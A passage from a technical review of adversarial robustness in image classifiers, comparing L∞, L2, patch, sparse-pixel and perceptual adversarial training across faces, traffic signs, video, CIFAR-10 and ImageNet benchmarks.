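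The two networks also responded differently to L∞ training itself. Plain training at 8/255 reduced the face network's clean accuracy by at least a third and the sign network's by less than three points. The face network had learned its features from a far larger set of pictures, and retraining it on about 3,000 may have damaged them. This is a guess, and the curriculum models' good clean accuracy counts against it.

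The smoothing results suggest caution about all these numbers. Under a 5% patch on faces, accuracy was 60.4% at σ = 0.25, 81.1% at σ = 0.5 and 62.0% at σ = 1. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be about 20 points better than both its neighbours, so differences of this size may depend on the particular patch or training run. Eight L∞ models all scored below the standard one, which is less likely to be chance, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

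The attack was also weak. Tong and colleagues measured how much less often an attack succeeds when several pictures must share one pattern. They optimized eyeglass frames to work even on the hardest picture in the group to fool. Against the VGGFace network, frames made for a single picture succeeded 99% of the time. The rate fell to 91% when 5 pictures shared a pattern, 52% with 10 and 23% with 20. This fits the table, where a universal patch covering 5% of the picture leaves the standard model with 80.7% accuracy. A strong attack made for each picture would leave the standard model with hardly any accuracy, so L∞ training could hardly lower it further. The harm from L∞ training therefore matters mainly when an attacker needs one sticker to work on many faces.

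### Was the training at fault, or the choice of attack?

Wu and colleagues blamed the mismatch between faint changes and physical attacks, because L∞ training had worked against L∞ attacks. They attacked the same curriculum models with 20 steps of L∞ PGD. On faces at 8/255, accuracy was 0% for the standard model, 69.4% for the model trained at 8/255 and 73.6% for the one trained at 16/255. On signs at the same bound, training at 16/255 raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.8%. Smoothing also worked against the L2 attacks it was meant to stop. Under an L2 attack of radius 3 on faces, accuracy was 83.0% with σ = 1, compared with 3.2% for the standard model.

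The comparison with the physical attacks is unequal, however, because those ran for up to 1,000 steps and the L∞ attacks for only 20. More steps do matter. When the L∞ attack on faces went from 7 steps to 20, the accuracy of the model trained at 4/255 fell from 65.1% to 46.6% at a bound of 8/255. But the stickers did not need their extra steps. Ten were enough to bring the 16/255 sign model down to 57.5%, well below the 86.8% it kept after 20 steps of PGD. (The PGD test used all 16 classes and the sticker test only stop signs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

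The 4/255 curriculum model on faces did much worse than the standard model under a 5% patch, even though its training had succeeded by two measures. It classified 97.9% of clean pictures correctly and scored 85.7% against the L∞ attack it had trained on.

DOA provides the best evidence for the mismatch. It uses the same datasets and networks and a similar training loop, but trains on rectangles instead of faint changes, and the resulting models withstand stickers and patches. If these networks could not learn robustness from strong attacks, DOA would have failed too.

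At large bounds, however, the difficulty of training does play a part. Despite the curriculum, the sign model trained at 32/255 did worse than the 16/255 model even against L∞ attacks, scoring 46.1% instead of 86.8% at 8/255. Trying to fix the mismatch by raising the L∞ bound towards the strength of a patch would therefore soon run into the training problem that Wu and colleagues had ruled out at small bounds.

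The mismatch alone should leave an adversarially trained model about as vulnerable to patches as a standard model. The face models were more vulnerable to small patches, so this result must also have another cause, such as the weaker tolerance for hidden parts suggested above.

### How far the protection from rectangles reaches

DOA trained on single rectangles but protected against eyeglass frames and scattered stickers too. It also worked against patches larger than those in training. The face model trained on rectangles covering 10% of the picture was 97.2% accurate under patches covering 15%, but its accuracy fell to 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. Accuracy on signs declined more gradually.

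The DOA models lost little or no accuracy on clean pictures. In the face comparison, the two full-search DOA models matched the standard model. On the full set of signs, the DOA model that did best against stickers scored 92.5%, compared with 98.7% for the standard model.

These results come from one face network and ten people. Tong and colleagues retrained five face recognizers with DOA on 100 people. They attacked each one with eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead (about 20% of the picture), and a face mask carrying a 16-by-8 grid of coloured cells. They confirmed the earlier result for VGGFace, whose accuracy was above 70% against both frames and stickers. But the mask still fooled four of the five retrained recognizers more than 70% of the time. The exception was FaceNet, where DOA cut the mask's success rate from 100% to 24% but gave considerably less protection against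 frames and stickers. DOA's protection thus depends on the network as well as the shape of the patch.

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reports a less favourable result for DOA. The paper proposes a face recognizer that moves its camera to get a second look, and for comparison it tests DOA on a larger network, with patches covering 8% of the picture. The task was to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Attacks that hide a person's identity succeeded 67% to 96% of the time against the DOA model, and attacks that imitate someone else succeeded 90% to 97%. Clean accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 88.9% without any defence.

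The 2024 model may have trained on patches much weaker than those in the test, which weakens this evidence against DOA. Its training patches came from 10 PGD steps of 2/255 each, so a pixel value could move at most 20/255 from its starting value. Wu and colleagues used up to 50 steps, and their best face models against universal patches were among those trained with 50. Still, the result suggests that DOA does not transfer to a new network and task without careful tuning.

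### From patches back to faint changes

Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test and attacked their DOA models with faint changes to the whole picture. The bound was 4/255:

| Accuracy under L∞ attack at 4/255 | Faces | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.7% | 61.6% |
| DOA | 0.4% to 3.4% | 77% to 80% |
| L∞ training (curriculum, 4/255 to 16/255) | 83.8% to 88.9% | 91.9% to 93.6% |

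On faces, patch training gave no protection against this attack. The DOA models classified between 2 and 16 of 470 pictures correctly, and the standard model classified 8 correctly. A linear classifier with the same resistance to patches would have withstood the attack, so the face network must have learned to resist patches in a way that a linear model cannot. The invented network with a cut-off in each cell shows one way this can happen, but Wu and colleagues did not look inside their models to check whether they work this way.

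On signs, DOA raised accuracy by 15 to 18 points, roughly half the gain from L∞ training. Including the universal-patch results, each kind of training helped somewhat against the other kind of attack on signs. On faces, the only such benefit was a small gain from L∞ training under patches so large that the classifier was useless anyway. In these experiments, whether training helped against the other kind of attack depended more on the dataset and network than on the direction of the test.

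Picture size may account for some of the difference. A change of 4/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of 6.1 in a face picture but only 0.87 in a sign, which has far fewer pixels. The same bound is therefore a much milder attack on signs, as the standard model's 61.6% confirms. A modest improvement in robustness would be visible on signs but might not be on faces, where the attack leaves 1.7%, though protection like that from L∞ training would still be visible there.

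The tests on faces and signs also differ in network design, number of training images and relative size of the rectangles, so they cannot show which of these differences matters. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) reports tests in both directions on a third dataset, UCF-101. It contains video clips of 101 human actions, and the frames used were 112 by 112 pixels. The L∞ attack had a bound of 4/255, and the occlusion attack placed a rectangle of 30 by 30 pixels, about 7% of the frame, at a random position in each frame. The paper also includes two attacks that neither model was trained against. One replaces a border 10 pixels wide around every frame, and the other changes 100 random pixels per frame by any amount, which makes it an L0 attack.

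| Accuracy on UCF-101 | Clean | L∞ | Rectangle | Border | 100 scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| L∞ training | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% |
| Rectangle training | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% |

L∞ training again helped a little against rectangles (4.5 points), as did rectangle training against L∞ attacks (9.2 points). Both gains are much smaller than those from training on the attack being tested. The video network is much larger than the sign network, and its results are closer to those on faces.

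The last two columns help explain why L∞ training fails against patches. Rectangle training carried over well to the border, and L∞ training did not, even though the border covers almost a third of the frame and looks nothing like a rectangle in the middle of it. The results were reversed for scattered pixels. L∞ training raised accuracy from 8.4% to 67.1%, although each of those pixels could change as much as a pixel in a patch. If strong changes to individual pixels were enough to defeat L∞ training, it should have failed here too. It apparently cannot handle many strong changes next to each other.

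The number of changed pixels could also explain the result, because the rectangle covers 900 pixels per frame and the scattered attack only 100. All the video attacks ran for just five steps, and the attacker in the L0 test did not choose which pixels to change. A stronger attack would lower every figure in the table, perhaps the 67.1% most.

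## Later tests on image classifiers

L∞ training protects much less against changes to scattered pixels when the attacker chooses the pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024) ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 in *Sparse-PGD*. Changing 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels lowered the accuracy of four L∞-trained models to between 5% and 7%.

Later tests of robust classifiers follow two designs. Some researchers compute a new attack for every picture on the model under test, as Zhong and Liu did. This comes closer to the worst case but is slow. Others compute a few patches on ordinary networks and test them on other models. This is fast enough to compare more than a hundred models, but, as with any transferred attack, a model that scores well may still be vulnerable to patches computed on it directly.

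### Scattered pixels

The attack of Zhong and Liu keeps a colour change and a score for every pixel. With a budget of 20 pixels, each round goes as follows:

1. Apply the colour changes to the 20 pixels with the highest scores, leave the others alone, and compute the loss.
2. Adjust the colour changes in the direction that raises the loss, as in PGD. The resulting colours can be anything a pixel can show.
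3. Adjust the scores in the direction that raises the loss, so that other pixels can enter the top 20.
4. If the model is still right and the same 20 pixels have stayed on top for three rounds, draw new scores at random.

They combine this with a gradient-free random search from *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022). The search swaps some of the changed pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the result if it brings the model closer to an error. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all the attacks fail, with up to 10,000 rounds each.

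| CIFAR-10 accuracy, by training | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞, 8/255 (four models) | 85–92% | 23–25% | 11–13% | 5–7% |
| L2, 0.5 (four models) | 90–95% | 31–44% | 14–26% | 5–14% |
| L1, 12 (two models) | 76–81% | 43–46% | 28–29% | 17% |
| Scattered pixels, best recipe | 90% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

L∞ training helps against attacks that change ten pixels, which leave the standard model with almost no accuracy, but most of the gain disappears at twenty pixels. Among the usual norms, L1 training helps most. Zhong and Liu suggest that this is because L1 attacks are also fairly sparse, so the model has already been trained on something similar.

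The size of the L1 budget matters too. A radius of 12 allows full-contrast changes to only 8 grey pixels, so changing ten goes slightly beyond what these models trained on, and changing twenty goes far beyond it. An experiment by Croce and colleagues fits this explanation. They attacked an L1-trained model by changing either 24 single colour values, of which each pixel has three, or 24 whole pixels. Changing 24 values from grey to the extreme gives an L1 norm of exactly 12, and the model kept 61.7% accuracy against the single-value attack. It kept 19.0% against the whole-pixel attack. An L2-trained model kept 36.6% and 14.3% in the same two tests.

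The last row of the table shows models that Zhong and Liu trained on their own attack, one for each budget. Part of these models' lead comes from a larger budget in training than in testing. The model in the 20-pixel test had trained on attacks with six times as many pixels. When the training and test budgets were equal, accuracy was 34.0%, still twice that of the L1-trained models.

Training on the right kind of change is not enough if the training attack is weak. PGD₀, an older sparse attack, also changes a limited number of pixels but often gets stuck on a poor choice of them. Two models trained on it scored 2.4% and 4.5% in the 20-pixel test, lower than any of the L∞-trained models.

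Testing with weak attacks also makes models look more robust than they are. One of the L∞-trained models in the table scored 49.4% under an older attack called SparseFool, 26.9% under PGD₀ and 5.9% under the full combination. This is a good reason to distrust the 67.1% that L∞ training scored against scattered pixels on video.

Even a strong white-box attack can make a model look more robust than it is. The best sparse-trained model kept an accuracy of at least 81.7% under the gradient-based attacks, but random search brought it down to 61.8%. Zhong and Liu attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer point to the most harmful changes. They also saw it in the L∞-trained models, where the difference was only about one to three percentage points.

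### The same number of pixels in a patch

Zhong and Liu turn their attack into a patch attack by scoring positions instead of pixels. The attack stamps a small square at the highest-scoring positions and optimizes the colours inside. The squares have roughly as many pixels in total as the scattered attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table compares standard models with models trained on scattered pixels and models trained on the same patches used in the test.

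| Accuracy, by training | CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 squares | CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 square | ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 squares | ImageNet-100, one 14 × 14 square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Scattered pixels | 46.7% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| The tested patch | 72.3% | 55.9% | 35.8% | 39.6% |

(The 1.7% in the last column cannot be exact, since it would amount to 8.5 of the 500 test pictures.)

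Training on scattered pixels protects considerably against small patches on CIFAR-10, but adds only 6 points against the two squares on ImageNet-100. Training on the patch itself works much better in every column. The patches cover only about 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.4% of an ImageNet-100 picture.

The ImageNet-100 model trained on scattered pixels has a reported accuracy of 61.2% when 200 scattered pixels change, but 10.0% when two 10-by-10 squares change. Two such squares contain at most 200 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 200 pixels could have made the same change. If both tests used the same pictures, the model's true accuracy against 200 freely chosen pixels is at most 10.0%, and the scattered attack missed at least half of the pictures it could have fooled the model on. The same argument applies to CIFAR-10, where two 3-by-3 squares contain at most 18 pixels. Accuracy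 there is 46.7% against the squares and 61.7% against the attack on 20 scattered pixels, which should be at least as strong because it can change any 20 pixels.

The attack apparently has trouble finding compact groups of pixels, even when changing them would do the most damage. Training examples made with it would then rarely include such groups, which may be why the trained model's protection against patches is so much weaker.

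This also changes how to read the video results, which suggested that strong changes next to each other are especially hard to resist. The ImageNet-100 results support this, since compact groups can be very effective there even with the number of pixels held equal. But they also show that a high score against scattered pixels may only mean that the worst arrangement was never tested.

Patch attacks have improved too. The CIFAR-10 model trained with 5-by-5 patches had an accuracy of 73.1% under the location-optimizing attack of Rao and colleagues, but 56.0% under the newer attack. Robust accuracies measured with older patch attacks may therefore be too high, including for patch-trained models.

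### Tests that are still missing

Zhong and Liu did not attack the L∞-, L2- and L1-trained models with patches, and the scattered-pixel results are not enough to work out how accurate those models would be under patches. A patch attacker has fewer options than one who may choose any 20 pixels, so a model that scores 6% against scattered pixels could do much better against a patch of the same size. Zhong and Liu also did not run L∞ or L2 attacks on the models trained on sparse changes or patches.

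The other two studies do not fill these gaps. Croce and colleagues tried patches only on normally trained networks. Rao and colleagues tested no Lp-trained model and attacked their patch-trained models only with patches. They found that protection can fail to carry over even from one patch attack to another. On German traffic signs, a model trained on patches in one fixed place had an error of 3.0% when the test patch was there and 85.6% when it was elsewhere. Protection carried over much better from patches made for each picture to universal patches. Against a universal patch aimed at one chosen class on CIFAR-10, their most robust model had an error of 9.1%, compared with 74.8% for a normally trained one.

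Zhong and Liu also tested an attack that lies between a patch and an L∞ change. It places a shape on the picture, like a watermark, and limits how far each pixel inside may move. They tried it on a normally trained ResNet-34 with a clean accuracy of 83.0%:

| Accuracy on ImageNet-100 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 208 pixels | 44.2% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Letter "A", 1,747 pixels | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

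The letter covers only 3.5% of the picture, and even at 8/255 it fools the standard model almost every time. L∞ training at 8/255 should help against this attack, since the set of changes the model trains on includes every watermark within that bound. At 64/255 the letter is well outside that set. An attacker has little reason to use the stronger version against a standard model, but might have reason to use it against an L∞-trained model, which the experiment did not include.

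### Ten patches for 127 models

Pintor and colleagues created ImageNet-Patch, a collection of ten adversarial patches for testing many models quickly. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and is meant to make a classifier predict one chosen object, such as a banana, a cup or an electric guitar. They optimized every patch on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet at the same time.

For each patch, they took 20 pictures from different classes and went through them 5,000 times. Each time, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees, moved it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction, and adjusted its colours to raise the chosen class's score on all three networks. They then pasted the patches, again with random rotations and shifts, into the 5,000 ImageNet pictures that RobustBench uses, and tested 127 public models on the resulting 50,000 pictures.

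The table lists nine of the 15 models with detailed results: the three networks used to make the patches, three other normally trained networks, and three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from RobustBench, each named here after the first author of the work that produced it. The last two columns give the share of patched pictures for which the attacker's class ranked first and in the top ten, respectively.

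| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Chosen class first | Chosen class in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet, standard | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
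| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50, Lp-trained (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-50, Lp-trained (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-50, Lp-trained (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

Pintor and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as similar in the Lp-trained and standard groups, but in their figures the Lp-trained group lost slightly less. The three Lp-trained models lost 13 to 16 percentage points and kept 72% to 79% of their clean accuracy, while the three standard models lost 20 to 28 points and kept 59% to 73%. However, the Lp-trained models had lower clean accuracy, so the two groups have about the same accuracy under the patch, and MobileNet, a standard model, has the highest of the six.

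The comparison also can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because all the Lp-trained models are ResNet-50s and none of the standard models in the table are. Still, the results show nothing like the harm that L∞ training did to face recognition under small patches in 2019.

Other kinds of training did at least as well without adversarial examples. A model trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains dropped from 83.8% to 77.4% accuracy, keeping 92% of its original accuracy. Another, trained with heavy data augmentation (artificially altered pictures), kept 82% of its original accuracy. But augmentation was not reliable, as another model in that group dropped from 56.6% to 19.1%.

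### Why the chosen class almost never wins

The Lp-trained models make many more mistakes when a patch is present, but almost none are the mistake the attacker wanted. For example, such a patch would fairly often keep a model from recognizing a stop sign, but would almost never make it classify the sign as a speed-limit sign.

The patch's target class also rarely came close to winning on the Lp-trained models, where it reached the top ten for only 3% to 5% of pictures. On GoogLeNet, it reached the top ten for almost half, so the patch often moved predictions toward the target class even when that class didn't win. A class picked at random from the 1,000 would be in the top ten for 1% of pictures on average.

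This could mean that Lp training makes a network hard to steer towards a chosen answer. It could also mean that patches made on ordinary networks rely on patterns that an Lp-trained network does not respond to, in which case a patch made for the Lp-trained network might work well. The collection cannot show which explanation is right, because Pintor and colleagues did not optimize any of its patches on an Lp-trained model.

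Experiments by Croce and colleagues show how little a low success rate proves. They made universal, targeted patches of the same size, 50 by 50 pixels, on two normally trained networks and tested them on new pictures at random positions:

| Chosen class first | Tested on VGG | Tested on ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made on VGG | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Patch made on ResNet | 3.3% | 94.9% |

Neither network had any adversarial training. ResNet would seem immune if tested only with patches made on VGG, although patches made on ResNet itself almost always succeed. The 0.3% to 0.5% rates for the Lp-trained models are therefore no lower than an unprotected network's rate can be when the patch was made on a different network.

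The patches of Pintor and colleagues should transfer better than these, because they were optimized to work on three networks at once. They reached 9.0% on GoogLeNet and 10.6% on Inception v3, but only 1.7% on MobileNet, which is also normally trained. How well a patch transfers depends on how similar the new network is to the ones used to make the patch. Adversarial training changes what a network responds to, so it probably makes the network less similar to AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, whether or not it also makes it more robust.

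The same problem affects plain accuracy. Croce and colleagues also ran Rao and colleagues' attack on the normally trained VGG and ResNet, using patches of 20 by 20 pixels optimized separately for each picture to cause any error. These patches fooled VGG on 98.3% of the pictures and ResNet on 82.2%, although they had less than a sixth of the area of an ImageNet-Patch patch. The larger transferred patches left the standard networks in the table with 41% to 54% accuracy.

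Croce and colleagues also ran a stronger test that did not need access to the models' gradients. They built universal patches by random search, using only the class scores the model returned. With these patches, VGG assigned the chosen class to 70.8% of pictures and ResNet to 30.4%. An attacker who can query a model many times is therefore much more dangerous than one who has only a ready-made patch. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and present the method as a quick first check that can be followed by an attack on the model itself.

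The results on transferred patches are directly relevant to an attacker who has no access to the model. Against such an attacker, Lp training seems to protect the model from being pushed to a wrong answer the attacker has chosen, whatever the reason, and to give a small relative advantage against errors in general.

### How much of the loss is just covering?

The ImageNet-Patch patches stay fairly close to the middle of the image, where the object usually is, so they will often cover some of the features needed to classify it.

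To measure this, Pintor and colleagues repeated the test on all 127 models with random patches. A random patch lowers accuracy by covering part of the image and adding a strange pattern. Any further drop under an optimized patch comes from the attack.

With random patches, the models lay close to a straight line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on patched pictures. With optimized patches, the models were more scattered around the line, and the Lp-trained ones lay above it, meaning they were more accurate on patched pictures than their clean accuracy would predict.

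The Lp-trained models seem to cope with a covered area about as well as their clean accuracy would suggest, and their advantage appears only when the patch is adversarial. These results do not support the idea, suggested by the face results, that L∞ training makes a network less tolerant of missing parts. The idea could still hold for faces, where the networks may have depended much more on small details.

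The random-patch results are only plotted, without figures for each model, so the 13 to 16 points that the Lp-trained models lost cannot be divided exactly between the effect of covering part of the image and the effect of the adversarial pattern. Covering may account for a large part of the loss, since the patches hardly raised the target class on these models. If so, resisting the pattern would not recover that part, and the models' remaining weakness to these patches is smaller than the raw drop suggests. Their weakness to patches made specifically for them is still unknown.

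### Adversarially trained vision encoders

More recent work on adversarial training is often about vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for another model to use. The best known is CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, can use CLIP as its encoder, so the encoder's robustness affects the whole system.

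*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP on adversarial pictures from the start of pretraining. The attack alters each picture so that the model matches it with the wrong text, and the training teaches the model to match it with the right text. LLaVA also became more robust when it used this encoder. Earlier methods briefly trained a finished CLIP model on adversarial ImageNet pictures, which greatly reduced its performance on unaltered pictures.

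Such gains may not extend to other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural variations of pictures, in classification, question answering and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). A robust version of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases.

Natural variation is a different problem from patches, and neither result measures how these encoders respond to a sticker in the scene. The ready-made ImageNet-Patch patches would be a poor test because they come from three convolutional networks trained to name objects, while CLIP learns from captions, so a failure to transfer would be unsurprising. A useful test would optimize the patch on the robust encoder, and also on the complete vision-language model if the attacker wants a particular answer.

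## How robustness carries over between other kinds of attack

L∞ training protects image classifiers only slightly against patches. Either patches are an exception, or adversarial training generally protects against little beyond the attacks it uses. To find out which, researchers have trained models on one kind of change and attacked them with others, such as warping, recolouring and artificial snow. Hardly any of these tests include patches, but they show how much protection usually remains when the attack changes.

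### Building a transfer matrix

The results of such tests form a transfer matrix. Each row is a model trained on one attack, each column is a test attack, and each cell gives the model's accuracy under that attack. Attacks differ in difficulty, so a cell means little by itself. An accuracy of 30% is poor if a model trained on the test attack reaches 80%, but good if it reaches only 35%.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, built a large matrix of this kind. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks, which were five types at six or seven strengths each. Three of the types limit the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the change. The other two work differently:

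- The JPEG attack changes the numbers with which the JPEG format stores small blocks of the picture, each by at most a set amount.
- The elastic attack warps the picture. Every pixel takes its colour from a nearby point, and neighbouring pixels shift in similar directions.

None of the five is a patch attack.

Training on elastic attacks was the clearest case of harm. At strengths of 4 and above, this training generally raised accuracy against equally strong elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against all the other types. The gain may be overstated, since Kang and colleagues were not confident that their attack found the worst warps.

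L2 training carried over better than L∞ training. At comparable strengths, it gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the other attacks.

### Why one strength can mislead

In a second paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned the comparison with specially trained models into a score. For one attack at six strengths, it is

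score = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the best six accuracies reached by training on that attack)

In an invented example with three attack strengths, a model gets 70%, 40% and 10%, while models trained on the attack get 80%, 70% and 50%. Dividing the totals gives a score of 100 × 120/200 = 60. Testing only at the weakest strength would have given 88, and testing only at the strongest would have given 20.

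The same thing happened with a real model trained on very large L2 changes. It seemed to resist weak elastic attacks well, but strong ones showed that its robustness had not carried over.

Kang and colleagues then averaged the scores for six attacks meant only for testing: L1, JPEG, elastic, simulated fog, simulated snow, and Gabor noise, which is a pattern of short stripes laid over the picture. Snow and Gabor noise hide parts of the picture, but neither is a patch. Kang and colleagues mention earlier attacks with stickers and eyeglass frames, but object that these require physical objects and suit only certain kinds of picture.

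The table gives L2 radii on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The last three columns are scores, not accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Average of the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
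| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Robustness from Lp training partly carries over to these attacks. L∞ training at 4/255 triples the average score, and L2 training raises it more. But a model trained on the test attack would score around 100, and even the best row reaches only about half of that.

Increasing the L∞ training perturbation beyond 8/255 raises a model's scores against L∞ attacks but lowers them against the six other attacks. Lost clean accuracy cannot fully explain the lower scores, because the L2 model in the last row has even lower clean accuracy and still scores 50.5.

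The patch results can be scored on roughly the same scale. On video, the L∞-trained model had 5.0% accuracy against rectangles and the rectangle-trained model had 69.0%, which gives L∞ training a score of 7 against rectangles. Rectangle training scores 26 against L∞ attacks. These scores come from different data and a single attack strength, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that patches are especially hard for L∞ training to protect against.

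Different norms remain a problem for adversarial training in recent work. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that reconstructs each picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It reports a 26.45% improvement over adversarial training in average robust accuracy across norms. This figure depends on how effective the paper's attacks were against the reconstruction step, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of trained models. The 2026 profiles in *Auto-ART* are also evidence of this problem, since L∞-trained models were weakest against L1 attacks.

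### Attacks that nobody trained on

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) kept the original title, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, for a later version of the benchmark with more attacks and newer models, some released as late as 2023. They report plain accuracy, averaged over eight attacks at medium strength. People correctly labelled 91.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of clean ones.

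The table shows three ResNet-50 networks and DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures and had no adversarial training.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Standard | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 5 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
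| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Across the other attacks, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%.

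None of the eight is a patch attack. Kaleidoscope is the most similar, since it lays polygons over the picture and optimizes their colours and edges, and Lp training helps least against it. Much of its effect seems to come from the shapes themselves. In a separate test with unoptimized polygons, a standard ResNet-50 had only 6.3% accuracy and an L∞-trained transformer had 10.2%. Two other standard networks had 47.7% and 60.7%, so a network's design or ordinary training can make a large difference. The test did not include a standard and an L∞-trained version of the same network.

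The full collection of 19 attacks also includes Prison, a patch-inspired attack that draws grey bars across the picture and optimizes only the pixels inside them. It does not count towards the average. Its medium setting limits the optimized change to 0.03, so unlike a patch attack, it cannot set those pixels to arbitrary colours.

DINOv2's high average suggests that a model can resist many unfamiliar attacks without adversarial training, but that average may be too high. DINOv2 had 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, but stronger L∞ attacks reduced it to zero. The eight attacks also use PGD, so better optimization might lower its accuracy against them too.

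*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks cover the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, warping, recolouring, JPEG changes and a distance based on human perception, but not patches. The paper mentions patches only as an example of a very different attack that a defender who prepared for faint changes might face.

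As in the earlier score, Dai and colleagues divide each model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the attack. The best average was 67.76 out of 100, from a model trained on three norms together. A model trained only on L2 changes, with a million extra synthetic images, scored 65.44. But when they took each model's result against its worst attack, the best score was 3.30, which corresponds to an accuracy well below the 10% expected from guessing. Warping was generally the hardest to resist, and no model scored above 38.48 against elastic attacks.

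### Training on perceptual distance

Since the attacker may choose a kind of change that the defender did not expect, one response is to train on a much broader set. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change that people would not notice. They measured how different two pictures look by comparing the activations they produce inside a neural network:

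d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂

Here φ(x) contains the activations from all layers, rescaled so that large values and large layers do not dominate. Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min-max problem, but the attacker may make any change that keeps d below a bound. A slight warp can greatly change many pixel values while keeping d small.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested perceptual adversarial training on ImageNet-100 against L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, and counted an image as correctly classified only if all five attacks failed. Accuracy was 32.5% after perceptual training, 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training.

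Perceptual training had a much smaller advantage in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues. Averaged over their eight attacks on ImageNet-100, it gave 26.2%, and L2 training at a radius of 18.8 gave 25.0%. (The paper's main text gives 22.6% for the best Lp-trained model.) An average is a less strict measure than one that counts a failure whenever any single attack succeeds, and several of the eight attacks are unlike the five in the original experiment.

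The five attacks did not include patches. Laidlaw and colleagues did not aim to cover them, because people may notice a patch. A patch could still satisfy the numerical bound. The distance averages over positions in the image, so a strong change in a small area may add little to it. Only a test with patches would show whether perceptual training helps against them.

### Common image corruptions

Ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather, which are not optimized against the model, are a more favourable case for Lp training. Earlier studies mostly found that adversarial training did not help against them, but those studies used ready-made robust models trained with large perturbation bounds.

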